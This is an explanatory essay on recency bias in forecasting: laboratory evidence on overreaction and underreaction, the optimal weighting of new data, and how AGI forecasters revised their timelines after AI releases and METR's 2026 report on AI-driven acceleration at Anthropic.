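# Recency bias and overreacting to the latest AI news in forecasting

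## What recency bias is and how much weight new data deserve

Recency bias is the tendency to give the newest events or data more weight than they deserve as evidence about the future. An investor who expects another year of gains after a year of rising share prices may have it, and so may a town that stops repairing its levees after two dry decades. In a newspaper column, *The latest bias to worry about*, the economist Tyler Cowen describes it as giving "disproportionate weight to the events of the recent past" when forming expectations and plans. People who forecast AI progress and revise their predictions after each new model are now often accused of it.

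Recency bias can make people too complacent or too alarmed. Most of Cowen's examples are of complacency after a period of calm. Americans thought of great pandemics as something from the distant past, and many assumed that a long apparent decline in antisemitism was permanent. But he adds that it would be the same mistake to assume that a recent rise in antisemitic attacks must continue.

The word "disproportionate" is essential to the definition, because changing one's mind after news doesn't prove bias. To show that someone has overreacted, a critic needs some idea of how much the news should have changed that person's mind. For simple cases, the end of this section gives an exact answer.

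Psychologists also speak of a *recency effect* in memory. People who try to repeat a list they have heard recall the last few items better than the ones in the middle. When Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, played students a recording of word pairs, they put the same two filler pairs at the start and the end to keep such effects out of their results. Recency bias is giving recent information too much weight, which can happen even when memory plays no part. For example, a forecaster with sixty years of figures open in a spreadsheet can still rely too much on the last two rows.

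### Why recent events feel likely

The usual explanation of recency bias is the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman's term for judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It is a fairly good rule of thumb because frequent things are mostly easier to recall than rare ones, and people gauge their own recall well. In one study, subjects had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across sixteen categories, the average guess correlated at 0.93 with the number people actually named.

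People can misjudge how common something is when examples are easy to recall for reasons other than frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third position, but 105 people judged the first position more common for most of the five, presumably because it is much easier to search memory for words that begin with K.

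Recency can mislead in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) write in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a later survey of their work, that recent occurrences are likely to be "relatively more available than earlier occurrences". In their example, a driver passes a car overturned by the side of the road and for a while feels that an accident is more probable, although one wreck is almost no evidence about the accident rate. They offer this as common experience, and none of the ten studies in the 1973 paper varies how recently anything happened. The experiments that compare people's judgments with a correct answer are a separate body of work.

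The 1973 paper also describes an opposite case, in which recent experience made people too calm. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people manage flood plains, found that managers seemed to treat the floods they had recently lived through as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

Weinberg and McCann (2019), in *Super Thinking*, a popular handbook of decision-making concepts, treat the influence of recent information as part of availability bias. As quoted in Sloww's summary of the book, *100+ Mental Models from Super Thinking by Gabriel Weinberg & Lauren McCann*, they say that one's view becomes distorted "thanks to information recently made available to you", and they blame "over-reliance on your recent experiences" within one's own "frame of reference", to the neglect of the wider view. This treats recency and availability as the same thing, whereas Tversky and Kahneman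 treat recency as one of several causes of easy recall, along with fame and vividness. The example of the forecaster with the spreadsheet also shows that a person can overweight recent data without relying on memory.

In physics, an object's speed depends on the frame of reference. Luggage on a moving train is at rest to a passenger but moving very fast to someone on the platform. Weinberg and McCann illustrate how a choice of frame can mislead with an experiment by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, who gave students an article about burglary. Burglaries had risen 2% in the latest year but fallen 10% over the decade. Some students saw a headline about the rise and others one about the decline, and the headline affected which facts they remembered. Both headlines were accurate, but a reader who remembered only the first would miss the longer trend.

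Forecasters can also take warnings against recent news too far. *Superforecasting* (2015), a book on unusually accurate forecasters by the political scientist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, ends with a list of commandments, the fourth of which is to balance underreaction against overreaction to evidence. In one of their examples, an article critical of North Korea appears in the official Chinese press. A forecaster reading it that day cannot tell whether Beijing is about to put pressure on Pyongyang or an editor merely slipped. Ignoring the article would be an underreaction in the first case, and raising the odds of a crackdown would be an overreaction in the second.

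Tetlock and Gardner report that the best forecasters tend to change their probabilities in small steps, such as from 0.4 to 0.35 or from 0.6 to 0.65, but make larger changes when a piece of evidence clearly favors one outcome over another. Good Judgment, the forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, keeps the core of this advice in its shorter version of the list, advising forecasters to tease "subtle signals from noisy news flows" and resist wishful thinking. The advice is sound but includes no amounts, so a forecaster who has just read the article about North Korea still does not know whether to move by two points or by twenty.

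### The inflation of 2021

American inflation in 2021 is a common example of what happens when people trust the recent past too much. Prices had been fairly stable for nearly four decades, a period economists call the Great Moderation. Within that period, Cowen points to the years from 2008, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sharply increased the money supply, inflation did not rise to match, and Americans became less watchful for it.

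Consumer prices rose at an average annualised rate of 6.93% in 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) collects forecasts made during the year. The Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%, the Blue Chip consensus of economists 3.37%, and the Congressional Budget Office 2.65%. Even the Cleveland Fed's estimate, which its staff update daily, averaged 4.49%. The series differ somewhat in what they measure, but all of them fell well short, even though the averages include forecasts made late in the year, when forecasters had already seen most of the outcome.

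Stevanović shows how older data could have improved forecasts of 2021 inflation. He starts with a standard statistical model that predicts each month's inflation from the month before and from the model's own last error. Fitted to data from 1960 to 2020, it gives a flat forecast of about 3.5% for 2021. He then adds, month by month, the errors that the same kind of model made over the twelve months from February 1978, when inflation was also climbing amid supply pressures. The adjusted forecast is 6.83%, a tenth of a percentage point from actual inflation.

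That result is almost too good, and it deserves to be discounted a little because Stevanović published it long after the outcome was known. He grants that the choice of a single reference year is somewhat arbitrary. But the resemblance to the 1970s was visible by December 2020, when an index of supply-chain pressure stood four standard deviations above its historical mean and oil prices were recovering about as fast as they rose early in the 1973 embargo. He also reports that he used the 1970s as his guide in May 2021 and got forecasts far above any others available at the time.

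Households provide a rougher test, because some people remembered the older data. In February 2021, before the large price surprises, the median American over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the coming year, and the median American under 40 expected 3.0%. By the middle of the year the gap was nearly two points. The older group was partly lucky to be closer to the truth, because it had also expected about half a point more inflation than the younger group for years before 2020, when inflation was low.

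The episode is not a clear-cut case of recency bias, because the model that missed the surge had the 1970s in its sample and weighted every month since 1960 equally. The calm years outnumbered the inflationary ones. Older data helped only once Stevanović selected the relevant part of it. People under 40 are a clearer example because they had no inflationary years to draw on.

As 2021 went on, forecasters made the opposite mistake. They had relied too heavily on recent decades, and now they gave too little weight to recent months. Annualised monthly inflation passed 6% in March and 10% in June, while the Blue Chip consensus for the year rose only from 2.4% to 3.3%. Advice that spring to be wary of the latest numbers would have made their forecasts worse.

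### The right weight on a new reading

Some apparent overreactions are reasonable. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, cites a 2008 study by Karlsson, Loewenstein and Ariely showing that people are more likely to buy insurance against a natural disaster just after living through one than before. The decision researcher Max Bazerman points out that someone who has come through a hurricane may have learned that their house is more exposed than they thought, so buying insurance then can be sensible even if it looks like availability bias.

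How much weight the newest evidence deserves depends on how fast the underlying quantity changes and how noisy the evidence is. For example, a politician's true level of support might drift a little each month, while a monthly poll measures it with some sampling error. The ratio q is the variance of the monthly drift divided by the variance of the sampling error. It is larger when support changes more or the polls are more accurate.

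Let P be the variance of the forecaster's error just before a new poll arrives, in units of the noise variance. The best new estimate starts at the old one and goes a fraction K of the way to the new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new reading − old estimate), where K = P/(P + 1).

K is the share of the expected squared gap between reading and estimate that comes from the estimate being wrong, the rest being noise. Once the forecaster has used the poll, the variance of the error falls to P/(P + 1). Then support drifts again, which adds q. After many rounds the gain and the loss balance, so that P = P/(P + 1) + q. Multiplying out gives P² − qP − q = 0, and the positive solution is

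P = (q + √(q² + 4q))/2.

When a forecaster repeats the same step every month, a reading k months older than the newest gets a weight of K(1 − K)^k. Engineers know this method as a simple case of the Kalman filter, and business forecasters call it exponential smoothing.

Now let the old estimate be 100 and the new reading 120.

| q | Best weight K on the newest reading | New estimate | Combined weight of the ten newest readings |
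|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | about 102 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | about 105 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.62 | about 112 | over 99.9% |

In the bottom row, the newest reading deserves more weight than all earlier readings together. A forecaster who moves to 112 is right to do so there, but the same move is more than six times too large when q is 0.01. In this setting, recency bias means giving the newest reading more weight than K, and underreaction means giving it less.

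Giving new data too much or too little weight can greatly increase a forecaster's error. Always using a weight of 0.62 when 0.10 is right makes the average squared error nearly five times as large as necessary, and always using 0.10 when 0.62 is right makes it more than seven times as large. So if two people disagree about q, they can accept the same formula, look at the same poll, and each think the other is badly biased.

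The values of K in the table assume a long record. When the record is short, the old estimate is less certain, so new data deserve more weight. Even at q = 0.01, the second reading in a record deserves about half the weight.

The formula also assumes that the quantity drifts gradually and doesn't jump. Inflation jumped in 2021, and weights that fade with age would have given data from the 1970s almost no weight. One of Stevanović's methods instead weights each past month, whatever its date, by how closely oil price growth in that month resembled oil price growth in December 2020. Models built to adapt to the latest data were of little use to a forecaster at that point, because their latest data were the low inflation readings of 2020.

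## What experiments show about overreaction and underreaction

In real forecasting, critics seldom know how much a piece of news should have changed someone's forecast. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control how the data are generated and can calculate the best forecast. People overreact in some of these tasks and underreact in others, in a fairly predictable pattern.

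### Too much weight on the last value

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, studied forecasts of random series. In their main experiment, 207 people recruited online saw 40 past values of a series. They then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, saw one new value after each round, and earned more for greater accuracy. Each series fluctuated around zero by a simple rule:

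next value = ρ × current value + random shock

Here ρ is the persistence of the series, which the researchers set between 0 and 1. The best forecast is ρ times the latest value. When ρ is 0, past values don't help predict the next one, so the best forecast is always zero. When ρ is 1, the series wanders without returning to any average, so the best forecast is the latest value. Participants did not know ρ or the average, but a simple regression on the values they had already seen would have come close to the best forecasts.

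Afrouzi and colleagues measured how strongly participants' forecasts followed the latest value, which shows how persistent the series would have to be to justify those forecasts. The last two columns below show what their estimates imply for a latest value of 40.

| Actual persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Best forecast | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 |
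| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |

Participants relied less on the last value when persistence was lower, but they still relied on it far too much. Statistical training helped little. The researchers repeated the task with 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science, and told about half of them the form of the equation. Afrouzi and colleagues report in their *Internet Appendix* that when the true persistence was 0.2, the informed students' forecasts implied a persistence of 0.65 and the other students' forecasts implied 0.56, a difference small enough to be chance.

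Forgetting is not an obvious explanation, because the past values stayed on the screen as a row of dots. Participants were in much the same position as the forecaster with sixty years of figures in a spreadsheet. Afrouzi and colleagues suggest that using older data takes effort even when the data are in plain view. A forecast h steps ahead combines the latest value with a belief about the long-run average:

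forecast = ρ^h × latest value + (1 − ρ^h) × believed average

In their model, people start with the latest value as their estimate of the average and correct it only partly, because looking back at earlier values takes effort. The latest value therefore affects the forecast directly, as it should, and again through the estimate of the average. When ρ is 0, the forecast consists entirely of that estimate, so overreaction is greatest.

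The model also predicts more overreaction at longer horizons, where the average matters more, and the experiments confirmed it. Participants overreacted even when forecasting ten steps ahead, which doesn't fit the simpler theory that people only misjudge the persistence, ρ. Someone who took ρ to be 0.62 when it was 0.2 would overreact strongly for the next value but hardly at all ten steps ahead, because 0.62 to the tenth power is less than 0.01.

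In a further test, the researchers drew some participants' attention away from the latest value. One group saw a red line at zero, and another had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before making each forecast. Both changes reduced overreaction, although neither gave participants new data.

### The revision test

Professional forecasters know things that researchers do not, and nobody knows the true process behind inflation or company sales, so it is hard to tell directly how much a forecast should have changed. Researchers often compare each revision with the remaining error instead. Suppose an economist raises a growth forecast from 2% to 3%, and growth turns out to be 2.5%. The revision was +1 and the error, outcome minus forecast, was −0.5. If outcomes regularly fall below the forecast after upward revisions, the economist is overreacting, and undoing part of each revision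 would improve the forecasts. If outcomes are regularly above the raised forecast, the economist is underreacting.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied this test to professional forecasts of 22 economic and financial series. They mostly found overreaction, and more of it in less persistent series. Afrouzi and colleagues found the same pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But stock analysts' sales forecasts showed underreaction for most companies, though the results still leaned further toward overreaction for companies whose sales growth was less persistent.

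Carelessness can look like overreaction in this test. If a forecaster means 50 but enters 55, the slip adds five to the revision and subtracts five from the error, which is the same pattern that overreaction produces. The test is also imprecise for series with low persistence, because good forecasters barely revise their forecasts of such series. The controlled experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the surveys, despite their artificial setting.

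### Stable and unstable settings

The people in the Afrouzi experiments faced series whose rule never changed. When the world itself may be changing, people often react too little.

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had 40 subjects at the University of Chicago watch a computer draw ten balls. The computer started with a bin of mostly red balls and could switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each ball, the subjects gave the probability that the switch had happened. The screen always showed the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, so the subjects had all the information they needed.

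Suppose the first two balls are blue, the bins are split 60–40, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%. The switch came before the first ball with probability 0.05, came before the second with probability 0.0475, and has not come with probability 0.9025. A blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue bin as from the red one. The odds that the switch has happened are therefore

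(0.05 × 1.5² + 0.0475 × 1.5) / 0.9025 ≈ 0.20,

which is a probability of 17%. If the bins are split 90–10 and the chance of a switch is 20%, the same two balls justify a probability of over 96%. (Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, compare the same two cases but print 92% for the second, which is the answer for a 10% chance of a switch.) A person who says 60% both times overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second.

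Massey and Wu call this tendency *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them. They predicted relatively more overreaction in stable settings with noisy signals, and relatively more underreaction in unstable settings with precise signals. The prediction is only relative, and the subjects underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. After a blue ball in the most unstable and precise condition, they raised their probability by 12 points when they should have raised it by 23. In the most stable and noisy condition, they raised it by 2 points when they should have raised it by about 6.

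These raw figures are weaker support than they look, because the shortfall was proportionally no smaller in the stable condition. The estimates from a model fitted to all the answers are more convincing. They imply that subjects treated a ball that should multiply the odds by 1.5 as if it multiplied them by about 2.1, and one that should multiply them by 9 as if it multiplied them by about 5.5.

*Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) found both overreaction and underreaction in a task similar to the earlier polling example. Participants forecast demand from noisy readings, and in some conditions the underlying level also drifted. The correct weight on the newest reading follows the same formula as K, with q again the ratio of the two variances. In one stable condition, the level never moved, so the correct weight was 0, but participants overreacted by using 0.39.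 In an unstable condition where q was 16, the correct weight was 0.94, and participants underreacted by using 0.70.

Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated those two conditions with 274 students at two universities. The students gave weights of 0.37 and 0.29 in the stable condition and 0.79 at both universities in the unstable one. All four weights were slightly closer to the correct values than in the original study, but the errors were in the same direction. Kremer and colleagues also found that misjudging the weight reduced participants' accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones.

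Li and colleagues assigned each of 240 students to one version of the ball task for 20 rounds, with feedback after every round. By the end, practice had only modestly reduced system neglect. Students improved in some conditions where the balls were very informative and not at all in others.

People can overreact and underreact to the same data. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, describes an experiment by O'Connor and colleagues in which business and doctoral students forecast series whose level sometimes shifted. The students detected the shifts later than exponential smoothing did, but they also projected random fluctuations into the future.

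### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer a broader explanation. People usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but not how far, as with the article about North Korea, so they treat it as moderately informative. As a result, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The theory assumes that people notice the news, and the researchers accept that very weak news may go unnoticed.

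In one experiment, 500 people saw a card drawn from either a green deck, which held more spades, or a purple deck, which held more diamonds. They then estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers varied signal strength by changing the mix of suits. With the weakest signals, participants acted as if the card were twice as informative as it was, so a card that should have moved them from 50% to 51% moved them to about 52%. With strong signals, they adjusted their estimates too little.

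Daniel Benjamin, an economist who surveyed earlier experiments on belief updating, concluded that underreaction was by far the more common mistake. But Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction only when signals were right less than 60% of the time, and they point out that none of the comparable studies in his survey, in which people saw a single signal, tested one that weak. People's apparent tendency to underreact therefore came partly from which signals researchers had chosen to test.

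Because card decks are an unnatural setting, the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at various points in imaginary professional games. A basket that gives a team the lead is weak evidence about the final result in the first quarter but strong evidence late in the fourth. Compared with estimates from a statistical model of real games, fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, with the switch coming in the third.

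### The excess-movement test

To study markets, Augenblick and colleagues needed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct probability. They built on earlier work by Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which starts from the idea that a rational person whose beliefs keep changing must be learning something. The person's uncertainty should therefore fall, on average, by as much as their beliefs move.

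For a yes/no question with probability p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Suppose a forecast goes from 30% to 50%, then to 25%, then to 45%:

- Movement is 0.20² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.1425.
- Uncertainty starts at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and ends at 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the reduction is −0.0375.
- Excess movement is 0.1425 − (−0.0375) = 0.18.

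The forecaster has changed direction twice and ended up less certain than before. A rational forecaster can have the same record by bad luck, even though it looks like overreaction. At the first step, for example, the forecaster at 30% might have been about to learn something equally likely to justify 50% or 10%. Either way the movement is 0.04. A move to 50% increases uncertainty by 0.04, so the excess is 0.08. A move to 10% reduces uncertainty by 0.12, so the excess is −0.08. The excess averages zero, as it should for a rational forecaster, but anyone who saw only the move to 50% would find excess movement.

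The average is zero because a rational forecaster's next probability must on average equal the current one. If it didn't, the forecaster could predict the change and should already have made it. The expected squared change from p to a new value p′ is then the average of p′² minus p², and the expected fall in uncertainty equals the same amount.

The test therefore needs many questions. Forecasts that start at 30% and run until the answer is known should have an average total movement of 0.21, whatever the subject. If the average over several hundred such questions is 0.35, luck is a poor explanation. The questions also need to be reasonably independent, because fifty forecasts that all jumped because of the same announcement are closer to one observation than to fifty.

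Augenblick and colleagues ran the test on more than 5 million transactions in a sports betting market, covering about 260,000 events, and on roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. News usually reveals little about a distant outcome and a lot about an imminent one, so they expected beliefs to move too much early and too little late, and they found this in both markets. In the options data, beliefs about the index swung back and forth for months while uncertainty hardly fell. Within two weeks of an option's expiry, movement was no greater than the fall in uncertainty. Option prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, so that result is harder to interpret, but the basketball experiment doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion.

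### Inferring causes, forecasting outcomes and following trends

How strongly people react also depends on what they have to judge. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Tony Fan, Yucheng Liang and Cameron Peng gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when inferring the hidden state behind a signal and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. For example, an investor might learn too little from a good quarter about whether a company is well run, yet raise next quarter's profit forecast too much. The forecast should depend on how likely it is that the company is well run, but Fan and colleagues find that people use a different shortcut for each task and that many do not see the connection.

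This result helps explain why laboratory studies find so much underreaction, while surveys of economic forecasts find so much overreaction. The laboratory studies mostly ask people about hidden states, such as which deck a card came from. Signal strength cannot be the whole explanation if the same signal produces both mistakes.

Most of the series in these experiments also have no trend. When a series does rise or fall steadily, people tend to forecast a flatter path than the data suggest, according to the research that Feddersen reviews. This can be sensible, because most trends fade, but people are also bad at grasping exponential growth. So although the warning against giving the last value too much weight is well supported for series that fluctuate around a fixed level, it may be bad advice for a quantity that keeps growing.

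### Tournament forecasters

Results from students and online workers may not apply to people who forecast seriously. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less skilled forecasters tended either to reaffirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

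Forecasters who update in small steps tend to be more accurate, which is the evidence behind the commandment to balance underreaction against overreaction. But this doesn't show that small steps cause accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues found that these forecasters owed their advantage to better initial forecasts, which left them with less to correct. A forecaster who starts at 10% when the evidence supports 60% will stay wrong for longer by moving five points at a time. A long run of small steps in the same direction is a sign of underreaction, because a rational forecaster's next move should be unpredictable.

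### Language models

Some forecasters now use language models, and at least one of these models overreacts as people do. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the Afrouzi task to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and measured overreaction with the revision test. The test's coefficient is zero for an ideal forecaster and negative for one who overreacts. It rose steadily from −0.46 for series with no persistence to −0.26 for series with full persistence. People also overreact more when persistence is lower. Since random noise in the answers also makes the coefficient negative, the size of the bias is less certain than the pattern.

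The researchers suggest that the model learned this tendency from its training text, which includes much financial journalism and investor discussion about recent performance. They cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which telling a language model to reason rationally did little to stop it from extrapolating stock returns. Further training worked better. After Gao and colleagues trained the model on about 30,000 examples of correct forecasts, the coefficients fell to between −0.07 and −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

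Qwen3-32B came out in 2025 and is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the result may not apply to them. Still, when a forecaster asks a model for a second opinion on the latest data, the model's errors may not be independent of human ones.

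## The case that AI forecasters overreact to each new release

Developers release new AI models every few weeks. Many forecasters predict when one will reach AGI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. They often revise their dates soon after a notable release. Critics think most of these revisions are too large, because a single release is usually a weak signal, and people in experiments overreacted to weak signals.

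In the 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes the general argument that an event you already thought possible should change your beliefs only a little when it happens. His main example is whether COVID began with a laboratory leak. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely. Under the first, the chance of a leak causing a pandemic is 33% per decade, and under the second it is 10%. The overall chance is then about 21%. If COVID did come from a leak, the first theory becomes 77% likely and the overall chance rises to about 28%. If it didn't, the overall chance falls to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 28% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of COVID hardly matters for that decision.

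Drawing large lessons from single events can also lead people from one mistake to its opposite. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement, which had close ties to the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. After the collapse, many people told the movement to denounce suspicious executives sooner and to insist on strong boards. A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. People then told the movement to accuse nobody without firm proof and to be wary of strong boards.

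Alexander allows several exceptions. An event may expose a flaw in the forecaster's model, or it may have seemed so unlikely that even one occurrence justifies a large change to the forecast. It can also remind people to account for evidence that has built up since they last revised their views. Much of the dispute about AI forecasts is over whether these exceptions apply.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

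Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed AI timelines twice in 2026. His first review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), was recorded in January and describes how optimism rose and then fell.

The optimism began with OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make models good at messier work. Some of the enthusiasm came from a demonstration of o3 in December 2024. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the results were well beyond what people had expected, but that o3's eventual release was underwhelming by comparison.

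In the second half of 2025, forecasters instead moved their AGI dates later. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, the forecast date for AGI went from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 by the time of Wiblin's review. A little of that shift was automatic, because a year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, but most of it reflected lower expectations.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, during this retreat. The first reaction on social media was mostly disappointment, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, and some people lengthened their timelines. Yet Wiblin judges that the model was exactly on the existing trend. Its name invited comparison with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although OpenAI had released o3 only four months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, blamed a botched launch. In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he argued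 that people had overreacted to r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that the same forces were now working against OpenAI.

Opinion turned again within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In his second review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found they could trust with substantial projects. He calls his first review perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. By July 2026 he had shortened his own timeline by about a year.

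Measured progress changed direction much less often. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index of AI ability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds one acceleration, in April 2024, before any of these swings. A forecaster who watched only the index would have had little reason to lengthen a timeline in late 2025 and shorten it again in early 2026.

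This looks like overreaction, but the evidence is limited. A forecast that moves and then reverses adds to excess movement, but the date of AGI is only one question. Karpathy also had new evidence from using better agents. His December comments were about how useful the agents had become, and he gave no new date for AGI.

Wiblin also lists technical reasons for the retreat of 2025. Reasoning models improved at mathematics and code but didn't suddenly learn to book flights or organise events. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, which developers could not keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the new kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of predicting the next word.

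These were sensible reasons to expect slower progress, but by July Wiblin had partly withdrawn the argument about thinking time, after Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that as models took on longer tasks, their cost stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge. He had doubted his own explanation even in January, because whenever one way of improving models had slowed down, the companies had found another. Forecasters who gave that longer record more weight would have lengthened their timelines less.

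The return of optimism is harder to attribute to a discovery. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills on the job, which many sceptics had considered essential. More computing power and training had made agents reliable enough to be useful about a year sooner than he had expected. That was real news about agents, but it didn't answer most of the sceptics' questions about AGI.

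### The Mythos jump

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer test of how much to infer from one surprising model. Anthropic's models had improved steadily for two years on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Mythos Preview then made about six months' worth of progress in three months. When Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, came two months later, the rate of improvement had returned to its earlier level, even though staff had been using Mythos Preview heavily in their research.

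Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos Preview's unusual size. The model was rumoured to have about five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as Anthropic's previous top models. Larger models generally perform better, so Anthropic may have made a gain sooner than it otherwise would have. Such jumps could recur every year or two, whenever a company trains a new largest model, with ordinary progress in between.

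These explanations lead to very different forecasts. Suppose AGI was six years away at the old pace. A one-off gain of three months would leave it five years and nine months away, while a permanent doubling of the pace would leave it three years away. Someone who saw only Mythos Preview could not tell which forecast was right.

Wiblin warned that two models released two months apart could not settle the matter, and later data favoured the explanation he had doubted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues against a single step. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one, but argues that the company's unreleased models show a lasting acceleration. Forecasters who relaxed after Mythos 5 were therefore also relying on a very small and very recent sample.

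### METR's report on Anthropic

Most of the data on unreleased models came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

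Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

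The public could not check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

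If METR is right, the faster pace began around October 2025, the same month Karpathy dismissed AI agents. The optimism that returned in December would then have been a fair response to a real change.

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project substantially revised its forecasts. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its members forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks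 before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli (2026) argues against such revisions in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, a post subtitled "people are updating too quickly". He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but changed his mind after more thought.

He first points out that METR studied progress in automating AI research. Many people with long timelines doubt that an excellent AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds on that point. This objection applies to the forecast for superintelligence but not to the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027.

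Tadepalli also proposes a rival cause, faster growth in experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but it did not rule out experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research implies that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual pace, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with AI's contribution unchanged. Tadepalli does not show that Anthropic increased experimental compute by that much, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

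His third objection is to the speed-ups that employees report. The case for believing those reports is that they fit the measured acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not work on the report, reasons backwards from a doubling of progress:

- If training compute stays on trend, better methods must account for the extra progress, so researchers must be improving their methods two to three times as fast.
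- If labour and experimental compute matter about equally in finding better methods, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. But they answered with emoji reactions on the company's chat system, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because METR's own research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

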